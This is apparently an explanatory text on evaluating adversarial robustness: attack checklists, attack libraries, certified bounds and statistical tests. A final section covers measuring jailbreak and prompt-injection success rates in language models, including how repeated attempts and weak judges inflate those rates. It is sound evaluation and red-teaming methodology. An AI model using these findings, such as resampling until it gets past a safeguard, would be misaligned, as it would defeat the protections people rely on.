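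| Remove the defence's protective parts | The attack succeeds | An unrelated component is blocking the attack |

The second check is that measured accuracy should not rise when the attack's budget grows. Any change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so an attacker with the larger budget could reuse every adversarial example found with the smaller one. If accuracy is higher at 8/255, the attack has missed examples it found at 4/255, and the rise does not show that the model is more robust.

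If accuracy levels off at 20% however large the budget becomes, that is a sign that the attack has failed. Accuracy should fall to the level of guessing or lower once the budget is large enough to turn every picture grey. With no limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a panda with one of a gibbon, so accuracy should reach zero.

The first check applies to white-box attacks. Rajhans and Khawarey's PGD attack on a phishing classifier failed this check, probably because its steps were too small to use the full budget. When an attack fails, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss after each step for a single image. If the loss moves up and down instead of mostly moving in the attacker's favour, a smaller step may help.

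An attack's loss can level off before the attack has found the worst change to the input. Croce and Hein found that fixed-step PGD often levelled off at a lower loss than APGD reached, whatever the step size.

Behaviour at one attack budget may not carry over to a larger one, which is a good reason to run the checks at the budget used for the claim. Durgule recorded the loss at every PGD step for two adversarially trained networks. At a budget of 0.1, the networks had similar final losses (0.388 and 0.440) and similar robust accuracies (72.98% and 75.26%). At a budget of 0.2, their accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule argued that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, but based this on the losses at 0.1 and the accuracies at 0.2.

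Passing every check doesn't prove that an attack is strong. Carlini and colleagues say that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy it. Croce and Hein found inadequate evaluations in papers that had tried to follow the advice.

### The same attack in different software

Two papers can name the same attack but run quite different tests. AttackBench measures these differences by giving each implementation the same number of queries on the same models. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises its results for 102 attacks on nine networks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

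AttackBench scores each attack by its optimality. It first combines the results of all the attacks, taking the smallest successful change that any of them found for each image. This gives the lowest known curve of accuracy against budget. Let $S_{best}$ be the area under that curve, $S_a$ the area under the curve for attack a, and $\varepsilon_0$ the budget at which the lowest curve reaches zero. Then

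$$\text{optimality} = \frac{C\varepsilon_0 - S_a}{C\varepsilon_0 - S_{best}}$$

where C is clean accuracy. An attack scores 1 if it matches the lowest known curve and 0 if it never lowers accuracy in this range.

On CIFAR-10, APGD had an optimality of 90.9% in the AdvLib library but only 26% in ART, another widely used library. If both figures applied to a model with a clean accuracy of 90% and an average accuracy of 40% under the combined attacks, over budgets from zero to $\varepsilon_0$, the AdvLib version would give an average of about 45% and the ART version 77%. A researcher who tested a baseline with AdvLib and an identical model with ART would see an apparent gain of 32 points, caused only by the choice of library.

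Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. They also found attacks that crashed because of bugs in initialization or class numbering. Some libraries return the last altered image instead of the best one found, so an attack that succeeds at step 60 may count as a failure if the model classifies the image correctly again by step 100.

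The number of steps is a poor measure of how much computation an attack uses, because some attacks restart several times or search for good settings internally, and each step may use more than one gradient. AttackBench instead counts every forward and backward pass.

Equal query budgets can favour a defence that takes more queries per attack step, though they make sense for comparing attacks. Suppose the attacker needs 20 random draws to estimate each gradient of a randomised defence. With 1,000 gradient calculations, the attacker can take 1,000 steps against an ordinary baseline but only 50 against the defence. Unless the threat model limits queries, it would be fairer to run the attack on each model until doubling the query budget barely changes the result.

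Attacks vary widely in how many steps or queries they need to converge. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with perturbations of up to 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, when each step changes pixels by 1 on the 0–255 scale, but they also cite a case that needed a million. Black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries, far more than Square Attack's limit of 5,000 in AutoAttack.

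Many image models preprocess each pixel by subtracting an average and dividing by a typical spread. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the spread is 0.25, a change of 8/255 after this step changes the actual image by only 2/255. A researcher who applies the attack's budget after preprocessing has therefore tested a much weaker attack than the paper states.

The attack also has to include any filter that belongs to the defence. Altering images to fool the classifier alone and then passing them through the filter is only a transfer attack on the full system. Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing the trained model with a simple script that runs the complete defence, so that others can test the same system. Rebuilding a defence from its description is slow; Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long re-implementing the ICLR defences as testing them.

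### Stronger collections and cheaper attacks

AutoAttack does not show how far its result is from the worst case. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a collection of minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change to an image that fools the model. Each attack gives an upper limit on the size of that change, and the collection keeps the lowest limit for each image. Adding attacks or queries can therefore lower the measured accuracy but cannot raise it.

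They used 17 models to decide how to divide queries among the attacks, adding queries where each one improved optimality most. They then tested the collections on 13 other models. The table compares their largest collection, which uses 12,000 queries per image, with AutoAttack at the standard budgets.

| Norm | Models on which the collection was at least as strong as AutoAttack | Average accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
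|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| $\ell_2$ | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

AutoAttack was still slightly stronger for $\ell_\infty$, the most common test. For $\ell_2$, its error was large enough to affect some comparisons. One ImageNet model led another by 3.9 points under AutoAttack (31.4% to 27.5%), but by only 1.9 points under the new collection (27.5% to 25.6%).

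The new collections' optimality scores measure distance from the best result in the same pool of attacks, so a score of 99% doesn't mean that the attack is within 1% of the worst case. The pool contains only white-box, gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't faithfully evaluate defences that obfuscate gradients, which are the most likely to produce a large false gain.

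A short test can be enough to show that a new defence is no improvement. If the new defence is already less accurate under an attack with 4,000 queries than an older one is under 12,000, the researcher can stop, because more queries can't raise the new defence's accuracy. This conclusion holds only for the attacks tested, since a different attack might still lower the older defence's accuracy. A short test that puts the new defence ahead is much weaker evidence, because more queries could remove the lead.

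Fast attacks have also become more accurate. In April 2026, *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, by Al-Najjar and Jelasity, proposed an attack that starts with the cross-entropy loss, takes a few extra steps to find a good starting direction, and then switches to the DLR loss. Its results for one CIFAR-10 model were close to those of the much slower targeted attack.

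| Attack | Measured robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 seconds |
| New untargeted attack | 67.44% | 275 seconds |
| Targeted APGD | 67.29% | 1,938 seconds |

Across the 12 models tested, the new attack's result was never more than 0.7 points above targeted APGD's. This makes it a good choice for comparing many candidate settings. But all 12 were robust models of the same general design, and the paper doesn't test the attack on defences with masked gradients, so the final comparison still needs a more varied set of attacks.

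### What a certified bound adds

A certified bound is a proven floor for accuracy. For each image, a certification method tries to prove that no permitted change can alter the model's label. Certified accuracy, L, is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. If $A^*$ is the true accuracy under the worst permitted attack and A is the measured accuracy, then

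$$L \leq A^* \leq A$$

The proof is easy for a linear model. Suppose the model's score for the correct class leads by 12 points. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of ε, an attacker can reduce that lead by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If that product is 10.5, as in the earlier linear example, the attacker can't change the label, but could if the lead were only 8.

A method can bound the effect of an input change by calculating the highest and lowest values that each unit could reach, but in a deep network these ranges tend to widen from one layer to the next. The proof may then fail even though no adversarial example exists, which leaves L well below $A^*$. Carlini and colleagues note that exact verification is often intractable even for networks of modest size.

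Certification gives limits for a robustness gain as well. For a defended model D and a baseline B, the true gain satisfies

$$L_D - A_B \;\leq\; A^*_D - A^*_B \;\leq\; A_D - L_B$$

Suppose the defended model has a certified accuracy of 35% and scores 52% under attack. If an undefended baseline scores 0% under attack, the true gain is between 35 and 52 points, and no future attack can reduce it below 35. If the baseline is instead an adversarially trained model with a certified accuracy of 5% and a measured accuracy of 46%, the gain could be anywhere from −11 to 47 points, so the defended model may be less robust than the baseline.

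Certified bounds have often been too low to show which of several strong defences is more robust. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that methods could certify a small amount of robustness on ImageNet, but that the best uncertified defences had far higher estimated robustness. Croce and Hein said in 2020 that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when large perturbations were allowed.

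A proof also covers only the tested images and the stated budget, so it doesn't guarantee the label of a new photograph or of a rotated image if the threat model excludes rotations. The restriction to tested images matters less for measuring a gain than for guaranteeing safety, since every test accuracy is an average over particular images.

Certificates can also reveal mistakes in the evaluation. If an attack appears to reduce accuracy below the certified lower bound, the attack exceeded its perturbation budget, the attack and the certification used different models or images, or the proof or its software is wrong.

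## How can a real gain be told from chance variation?

A measured gain is probably real if it is at least two or three times as large as the variation expected from repeating the experiment. What has to be repeated depends on the claim. If one trained model is claimed to be more robust than another, the weights are fixed and the variation comes mainly from the random draw of test inputs. If a training method is claimed to produce more robust models, the gain also has to hold for other random seeds, which set a network's starting weights and the order of its training images. Randomness in the attack or the defence affects both claims, because the same model can score differently on the same images when tested again.

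### The number of test images

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured accuracy and the accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar inputs. For an accuracy A measured on n independent inputs it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

At an accuracy of 30%, the standard error is about 2.0 points on 512 images and 0.46 points on 10,000. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side, which gives 26% to 34% for the smaller set and 29.1% to 30.9% for the larger.

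Researchers use small test sets when attacks are slow. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested a purification defence and most of its baselines on 512 images. Two ResNet-50 baselines for ImageNet had robust accuracies of 31.06% and 26.95% on those images, compared with 29.22% and 26.24% on the RobustBench leaderboard. Two other baselines scored 2.9 and 1.1 points higher than on the leaderboard, so the 512 images were probably a little easier than the leaderboard's. The leaderboard figures also have some sampling error, since Croce and colleagues use a fixed sample of 5,000 ImageNet images instead of all 50,000.

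Scoring the baselines again on the subset halved the measured gain for the purified ResNet-50. It scored 40.93%, which is 6.0 points above the best baseline's leaderboard score but 3.0 points above that baseline's score on the same images. For another network, DeiT-S, Nie and colleagues took the baseline's accuracy from its own paper and found a gain of 7.7 points. An easy subset could account for a point or two of that gain.

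They also write that the relative performance of the baselines stayed the same on the subset. Their tables contain three pairs of models with the same architecture that swapped places. The leaderboard gaps between them were only 0.1 to 0.7 points, far too small for 512 images to settle. (Sampling error is also the lesser problem here, since later attacks with correct gradients broke defences of this kind.)

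### Comparing two models on the same images

When two models are tested on the same images, the standard errors of their accuracies are a poor guide to the error in the difference. The models tend to misclassify the same images, and an unusually easy sample raises both scores. The comparison should therefore use the images that only one model classifies correctly.

Let b be the number of images that only the defended model gets right under attack, and c the number that only the baseline gets right. Give each image a score of +1 in the first case, −1 in the second and 0 if the models are both right or both wrong. The average score is the gain:

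$$G = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

The squared scores average (b + c)/n, so the variance of the scores is (b + c)/n − G². Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the standard error of the gain:

$$SE(G) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose two models are tested on the same n = 1,000 examples, with b = 60 that only the new model gets right and c = 40 that only the old model gets right. The gain is 2.0 points, with a standard error of 1.0 point. If both models are about 50% accurate, treating their scores as independent would give a standard error of 2.2 points, and the gain would look like noise.

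The pairing works even when a white-box attack alters each image differently for each model, because each pair is the two models' results for the same original image.

McNemar's test measures how unlikely the difference between b and c would be if neither model were better. Its statistic, (b − c)²/(b + c), must exceed 3.84 for significance at the 5% level. In the example it is 400/100 = 4.0, just above that threshold. The test's approximation works well when b and c are both above about 50, and Raschka recommends an exact calculation for smaller counts. The exact calculation treats each disagreement as a coin toss and gives a probability of 5.7%, so this gain is borderline.

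Two models' accuracies aren't enough to tell a real gain from chance variation. In Raschka's example, two models have accuracies of 99.7% and 99.6% on 10,000 inputs. If the first model alone is right on 11 inputs and the second alone on 1, the p-value, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven between equally good models, is 0.4%. If the split is 25 to 15, the p-value is 11% with the same accuracies. The standard error of a gain from 50% to 52% robust accuracy on 1,000 images can be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.1 points, depending on how often the models disagree.

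Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to testing language models, therefore recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores. The correlation ρ is enough to recover the paired error from the separate ones:

$$SE(G) = \sqrt{SE_D^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\, SE_D\, SE_B}$$

In the example with 60 and 40 disagreements, ρ is about 0.8 if the accuracies are 52% and 50%.

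Researchers can use the same formulas to choose the size of a test. If two models disagree on 10% of images, a test needs about 7,800 images for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1 point at the 5% level. With 512 images, the true gain would have to be about 3.9 points for the same chance of detection.

### From one trained model to a training method

McNemar's test compares two particular networks. It doesn't show whether training them again would give the same result, so claims about a training method need several runs of each method.

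In adversarial training, accuracy under attack usually varies by less than a point between runs. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023), five runs of ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 averaged 52.6% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.18 points. Five runs with the new method averaged 54.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. In *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025), which deals with unbalanced classes, five runs scored between 22.1% and 22.5%. Other papers found more variation. *Robustifying $\ell_\infty$ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) reports standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.7 points for two methods, with four runs each. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports standard deviations between 0.2 and 0.7 points for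 four methods, with three runs each.

If each method has K runs, and the standard deviations between runs are $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_B$, the seeds contribute this much to the standard error of the average gain:

$$SE_{seeds} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_B^2}{K}}$$

For the self-distillation method on CIFAR-10, this error is 0.10 points, which is small compared with the gain of 2.3 points. But all ten networks were tested on the same images, so repeating the training doesn't measure the error from sampling those images. If the two kinds of model disagreed on 10% of 10,000 images, the sampling error would be about 0.3 points, three times the error from the seeds. The gain would still be about seven times the combined error.

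Smaller gains are harder to distinguish from chance. Two versions of the new method for sparse attacks, which change only a few pixels, scored 63.0% and 62.1%. The difference of 0.9 points has a standard error of about 0.5 from variation between seeds alone. With only three runs per method, the standard deviations are rough estimates, so a 95% interval extends 2.8 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. The interval runs from −0.6 to 2.4 points, which includes zero, so the difference may be due to chance.

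Alqithami used ten seeds to compare the clean accuracy of training methods, pairing the runs by seed and applying a sign-flip test. If a method has no effect, each seed's difference in accuracy is as likely to be negative as positive. Ten differences have 1,024 possible patterns of signs, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/1,024, or 0.2%. With five seeds it is 2/32, or 6%, so the test cannot reach the 5% level however large the gain.

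Certified robustness can vary far more between seeds than clean accuracy does. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds. The standard deviation of clean accuracy was 0.057 percentage points. Certified robustness, measured as the share of 100 images on which a network was proved robust, averaged 54% at a perturbation budget of 0.007, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation of certified robustness was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the budget.

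The MNIST result is less worrying than it sounds. Average certified robustness fell from 82% at a budget of 0.006 to 22% at 0.008, so in this range a seed that makes a network only slightly more resistant can raise its score by many points. The networks also had no adversarial training, so defended models may not show the same variation.

Le and Cao compare these figures with 11 papers on certified robustness, whose largest claimed gains ranged from 2.0 to 9.9 points. None gave a confidence interval. That is a fair criticism, but it doesn't show that the gains were due to chance, because the papers used different networks and training methods. Le and Cao would have to repeat those methods with several seeds to find out.

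They also object to picking the most robust seed and reporting its score. That practice is plainly wrong when the claim is about a training method. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.5 points, the best of ten runs is on average about 0.8 points above the mean, enough to make a method look slightly better than an equally good baseline trained once. A developer who will deploy one particular network can reasonably choose the best seed, but should score it on images that weren't used to choose it.

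A lucky seed may not stay ahead on new images. Le and Cao split their 100 images in half and compared the seeds' scores on each half. The correlation was at least 0.97 for MNIST, so those networks really did differ. It was as low as 0.31 for the Mars networks, which they take as a sign that a seed's advantage may not carry over. But with only 50 images in each half, sampling error can be as large as 7 points and could hide real differences between the seeds.

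### Randomness in the attack and the defence

Repeating a standard attack usually changes the score very little. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on four models, and the standard deviation of robust accuracy was at most 0.018 points. Software library versions had a larger effect, changing the clean accuracy of the same ImageNet model by up to 0.16 points on 5,000 images.

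A randomised defence can also give stable scores. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) tests a method that adds its own small change to every image before classifying it. The method's scores mostly varied by around 0.1 points over three evaluations. Stable scores don't mean the attack is strong, because a faulty attack can miss the same adversarial examples every time.

Averaging over an attack's random restarts would overstate robustness, because an attacker who starts from several random points can keep whichever attempt succeeds. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), a CIFAR-10 model had 57.2% accuracy under a 100-step attack without restarts. An outside evaluator used 1,000 restarts and got 52.9%, but on only 1,000 images. If the first figure covers the full test set, the choice of images adds a standard error of about 1.5 points to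 the difference. The restarts almost certainly lowered accuracy, but the reduction could be from about 1 to 7 points. Running both attacks on the same 1,000 images would have narrowed this range considerably.

### Results that are not independent

Testing more models on the same images does not enlarge the sample of images. Suppose five seeds of a defence each classify the same 1,000 attacked images with 30% accuracy. Treating the results as 5,000 independent inputs gives a standard error of 0.65 percentage points. If the results for any two seeds have a correlation of 0.8, the true standard error is about 1.3 points, only slightly below the 1.4 for a single seed. The researcher should average the five results for each image first, then calculate the standard error from the 1,000 averages.

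Inputs that come in groups, such as frames from the same video, have a similar problem. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for correlation within each group. In simulations from *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), the clustered standard error was 1.4 to 2.1 times the ordinary one.

The folds of a cross-validation aren't independent either. With five folds, any two training sets share three-quarters of their data, so an unusual group of training images can affect several models at once. A common mistake is to apply a t-test to the five differences in accuracy as if they were independent, which produces too many false positives. Raschka describes an alternative by Dietterich that splits the data in half five times, trains on each half and tests on the other. The two training sets within each split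 don't overlap, and in Dietterich's simulations the test had a low false positive rate. It needs ten training runs per method, each on half of the data, which takes a lot of computation when the training is adversarial.

### Choosing the best of many defences

A 5% false positive rate applies to one planned comparison, but four models make six pairs. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and tested every pair at the 5% level. At least one difference was "significant" in 19% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4%.

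The correction can change published rankings. Mandujano Reyes compared six language models on the same 1,497 questions, which gives 15 pairs. Five differences were significant before the correction and three after it. One of those three would not have been significant under a different but equally defensible analysis, which gave it a p-value of 0.34%, just above the corrected threshold of 0.33%.

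Corrections also make it easier to miss a real gain, an objection that Raschka quotes from Perneger. Holm's method loses less statistical power than Bonferroni's and gives the same protection against false positives. With 15 comparisons, it tests the smallest p-value against 5%/15, the next against 5%/14 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Naming the one comparison that matters before running the test also reduces the loss of power.

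These corrections don't change the winner's measured gain, which tends to be too large. Suppose 20 defences all have a true robust accuracy of 50%, the same as the baseline, and a researcher tests them on 1,000 images. If the scores have a correlation of 0.8, the highest-scoring defence will appear to gain about 1.3 points on average, for the same reason that tuning produces optimistic scores. Testing the winner once on new images removes this bias.

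### An interval for a relative drop

If r, the number of images that turn from wrong to right under attack, is zero, the relative drop R is simply the share of initially correct images that the attack flips. Its standard error is about

$$SE(R) = \sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{nC}}$$

With 1,000 images, a clean accuracy of 80% and a robust accuracy of 40%, the relative drop is 50% and its standard error is 1.8 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent gives 2.1 points, which is too large because both are measured on the same images.

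Resampling the images, known as bootstrapping, also works when r isn't zero and when the researcher wants to compare the relative drops of two models:

1. Make a table with one row per original image and four columns, recording whether the baseline and the defended model each classified it correctly before and after the attack.
2. Draw n rows at random with replacement, keeping all four results in a row together.
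3. Calculate both clean accuracies, both robust accuracies, the two relative drops and the difference between the drops.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 differences and discard the lowest and highest 2.5%. The rest span a 95% interval.

Drawing whole rows preserves the pairing between clean and attacked results and between models. Resampling each column separately would break both pairings and usually make the interval too wide. If the images come in groups, the researcher should draw whole groups.

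The interval accounts only for variation from the choice of test images. For a claim about a training method, each repetition should also resample the training runs with replacement, separately for each method, and average their results. With three or five runs per method, the resulting interval is rough and usually too narrow.

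## When can attack success rates of language models be compared?

Two attack success rates can be compared if they are based on the same kind of requests, the same definition of success and the same number of attempts. The judge, meaning the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, must also miss the same share of real successes and wrongly flag the same share of failures for each model. Published rates often differ in the requests, the definition of success or the number of attempts, so a lower rate doesn't always mean a safer model.

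### What changes when the output is text

An attacker can usually send a language model any text, so there is no perturbation budget ε. The threat model has to include other limits, such as how many messages the attacker can send and whether the attacker sees the replies. In a jailbreak, the attacker words a request so that the model helps with something it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or other material that an AI agent reads while working for somebody else.

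A classifier's label is right or wrong, but a judge has to decide whether a language model's reply is harmful. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for phrases typical of refusals, or another language model.

Language models also usually generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Suppose a researcher tries 100 harmful requests ten times each and gets 60 harmful replies, spread across 20 of the requests. The success rate is 6% per attempt, or 20% per request if one harmful reply counts as a success. Both figures are correct, but comparing one model's rate per attempt with another's rate per request doesn't show which model is more robust.

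Attack success rates also depend on which requests researchers use. Some researchers keep only requests that the model refuses without an attack, which makes the rate similar to the conditional success rate for classifiers. Others include requests that the model would have answered anyway.

Refusing harmless requests is the counterpart, in language models, of losing clean accuracy. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0% and is useless. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on cyber-related coding tests, but also refuses more legitimate ones. Anyone claiming a gain should therefore report the refusal rate on harmless requests for both models being compared.

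### Two conditions for a fair comparison

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) compares attack success rates to survival rates in medicine. If a larger share of patients survive two years on a new treatment than survive three years on an old one, that doesn't show the new treatment is better. A larger trial wouldn't help, because the two survival rates measure different things.

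They set out two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires the underlying quantities to be worth comparing. Measurement validity requires the published rates to measure those quantities accurately. For K attempts per request, the quantity might be

$$\alpha_K = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\text{at least one of } K \text{ replies to } P \text{ is a success}\right]$$

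Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of harmful requests that the researcher cares about, and P is a request drawn from it. "Success" means what an ideal judge would call a success, so the actual judge's verdicts are only estimates. Changing K, $\mathcal{D}$ or the definition of success changes the quantity being measured.

Their main example of incoherence comes from a paper that compared two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from Meta. Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89%, and an older method called GCG had 31%. For the first figure, a request counted as broken if at least one of 392 replies was harmful, while the second was based on one reply per request. With 392 attempts, even a method that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once for 98% of requests. Generation Exploitation may still be the better method, but these figures can't show that.

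Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how well an attacker could do by repeating the same request. An earlier study had allowed each of 17 jailbreaks about 50 attempts, but had tried each unmodified request only once, with a success rate of 31% on Llama 2 7B Chat. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each unmodified request, the success rate was 83%. In the earlier study, the best jailbreak reached 88%, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 5-point gap between repeated requests and the best jailbreak means little. But the rise from 31% to 83% is too large to ignore, and a new jailbreak should have to beat repeated requests with the same number of attempts.

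The requests in that study also raised a validity problem. They were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for "tips for successfully using adult dating apps". Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that complying would clearly break it in one case, clearly wouldn't in two, and was borderline in seven. Many of these requests only asked whether the model could do something forbidden, rather than asking it to do so. A high success rate on them is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

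### How the number of attempts changes a gain

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

The table applies this to a defence that cuts the success rate per attempt from 1% to 0.1%.

| Attempts | Without the defence | With the defence | Difference | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.9 points | 90% |
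| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 8.6 points | 90% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 53.9 points | 85% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% | 36.8 points | 37% |

The same defence can look excellent against an attacker with ten attempts and mediocre against one with a thousand. Researchers could also choose the number of attempts that gives the largest percentage-point difference in success rates. However many attempts are allowed, the attacker needs about ten times as many with the defence to have the same chance of success. For example, a 50% chance takes 693 attempts instead of 69. This ratio may be the most useful measure of the gain for a company that can limit attempts.

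Real attempts are often not independent. Some requests or attacks are much more likely to succeed than others. In the extreme case, a 1% average could come from one request in 100 that always succeeds and 99 that never do. The success rate would then stay at 1% even after a thousand attempts at each request. If the success probability varies between requests but the attempts at each request are independent, using the average probability in the formula overestimates the success rate.

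Published figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show a gap of this kind. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, the single-attempt rate would imply 38% with ten attempts, close to the reported figure, and 99% with 100, far above it.

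*Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) measured the variation directly by running 384 attacks 50 times each. Many of the attacks almost never worked, while others succeeded much more often. An average success rate hides this difference. If 100 attacks each work 10% of the time on one model, while on another model ten always work and 90 never do, both models have the same average. But if each attack is tried 20 times, about 88 will succeed at least once on the first model and only ten on the second. The second model isn't necessarily safer, since an attacker who finds one of the ten can reuse it every time.

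The formula can also underestimate the success rate, because an attacker who learns from each failure may do better on later attempts, as adaptive attacks do against classifiers. Developers therefore need to measure success rates at several numbers of attempts rather than calculate them all from one rate.

### How judge errors change a gain

Suppose a judge catches a share t of real successes and wrongly flags a share f of failures. If α is now the true success rate per attempt, the measured rate is on average

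$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

If a judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 5% of failed ones, a defence that reduces the true success rate from 20% to 5% reduces the measured rate from 22% to 9.25%. The measured relative reduction is then 58%, when the true one is 75%. The measured difference is more accurate, at 12.75 percentage points instead of 15, because the judge's errors only multiply it by 0.85, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The relative reduction is less accurate because false positives make up over half of the defended model's measured rate.

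If t and f are known, a researcher can recover the true rate by subtracting f from the measured rate and dividing by t − f. This works only if the judge has the same error rates on both models. Suppose a defence doesn't change how often the model complies, but changes the style of its responses so that the judge catches only 40% of successes. The measured rate falls from 22% to 12%, an apparent reduction of 45%. A weak attack on a classifier can similarly create a false gain.

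Two models' measured attack success rates can fail to be comparable even if the judge's overall accuracy is the same for both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both models have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge labels 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed attacks as successful for the first model, but 90% and 30% for the second.

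In one published case, changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. Under a rule-based judge, a jailbreak succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a judge built on ChatGPT, it succeeded on 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

When a test counts a request as broken after a single flagged reply, more attempts make a false alarm more likely. If a model never complies but the judge wrongly flags 5% of its replies independently, about 92% of requests will have at least one flagged reply after 50 attempts. The measured attack success rate would then be about 92%, although the true rate is zero.

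### How reliable judges are

Recent studies have found large errors in both directions. In *PandaGuard* (2025), a benchmark of jailbreaks and defences, the rule-based judge consistently gave much higher success rates than the three language-model judges. It mainly detected refusals, so it would count a vague or irrelevant reply as a success. The language-model judges agreed only moderately with one another.

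*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 6,642 replies, produced by five attacks on four models. With harmful and harmless replies balanced, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. But people labelled only replies that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. This left out plain refusals, which are the most common replies and the easiest to judge. The result therefore shows that judges struggle with doubtful cases, but not that they misjudge half of all replies.

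Most of the flagged replies were false alarms. By the paper's counts, 1,437 were harmful and 5,205 were harmless, so only 22% were harmful, although the paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round. In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack that could make up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest measured success rate but the lowest after correction for false alarms. The correction multiplies the measured rate by the share of flagged replies that are harmful, so it ignores any successes that the first judge missed.

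Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because they were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously. Average accuracy rose to 70% when the researchers kept only the 41 types of request that the judges had assessed most accurately. Some of this improvement may be luck, because the researchers appear to have used the same labels to choose the types and to measure the improvement.

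*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) reports the opposite error. Eight language models used the same written instructions to sort the same 900 replies from one model into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Three of the eight, all small models, labelled many compliant replies as evasive, often when the harmful content was presented as fiction or history.

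One of the small judges labelled none of 900 replies from a second model as compliant, yet it agreed with the study's reference judge on 78% of them. The reference judge classed about 72% of the replies as refusals, so a judge that labelled every reply a refusal would have agreed with it almost as often.

Bin Safi recommends publishing how many replies each judge put in each class, which takes no extra work and would have revealed the problem immediately. For the first model, the highest compliance rate was about 25 times the lowest, although the judges scored identical text. With the three small judges left out, the highest rate was still about twice the lowest.

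The judge's written instructions also affect the measured attack success rate. For one judge, later decisions about how to label unclear cases raised the share of replies not counted as refusals from 42.3% to 58.7%, while the compliance rate hardly changed. If every non-refusal counted as a success, the attack success rate would rise by the same amount, even though the model had not changed.

Human labels are a useful check on a judge, but they depend on the definition of harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions wouldn't work. Someone worried about real damage might count only replies that would help an attacker. A judge that is accurate under one of these definitions can be inaccurate under the other.

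### What zero successes can establish

If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. If all 520 attacks in a test fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.57%, as Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. This bound covers only attacks like those in the test, and an attacker with a better method may succeed far more often.

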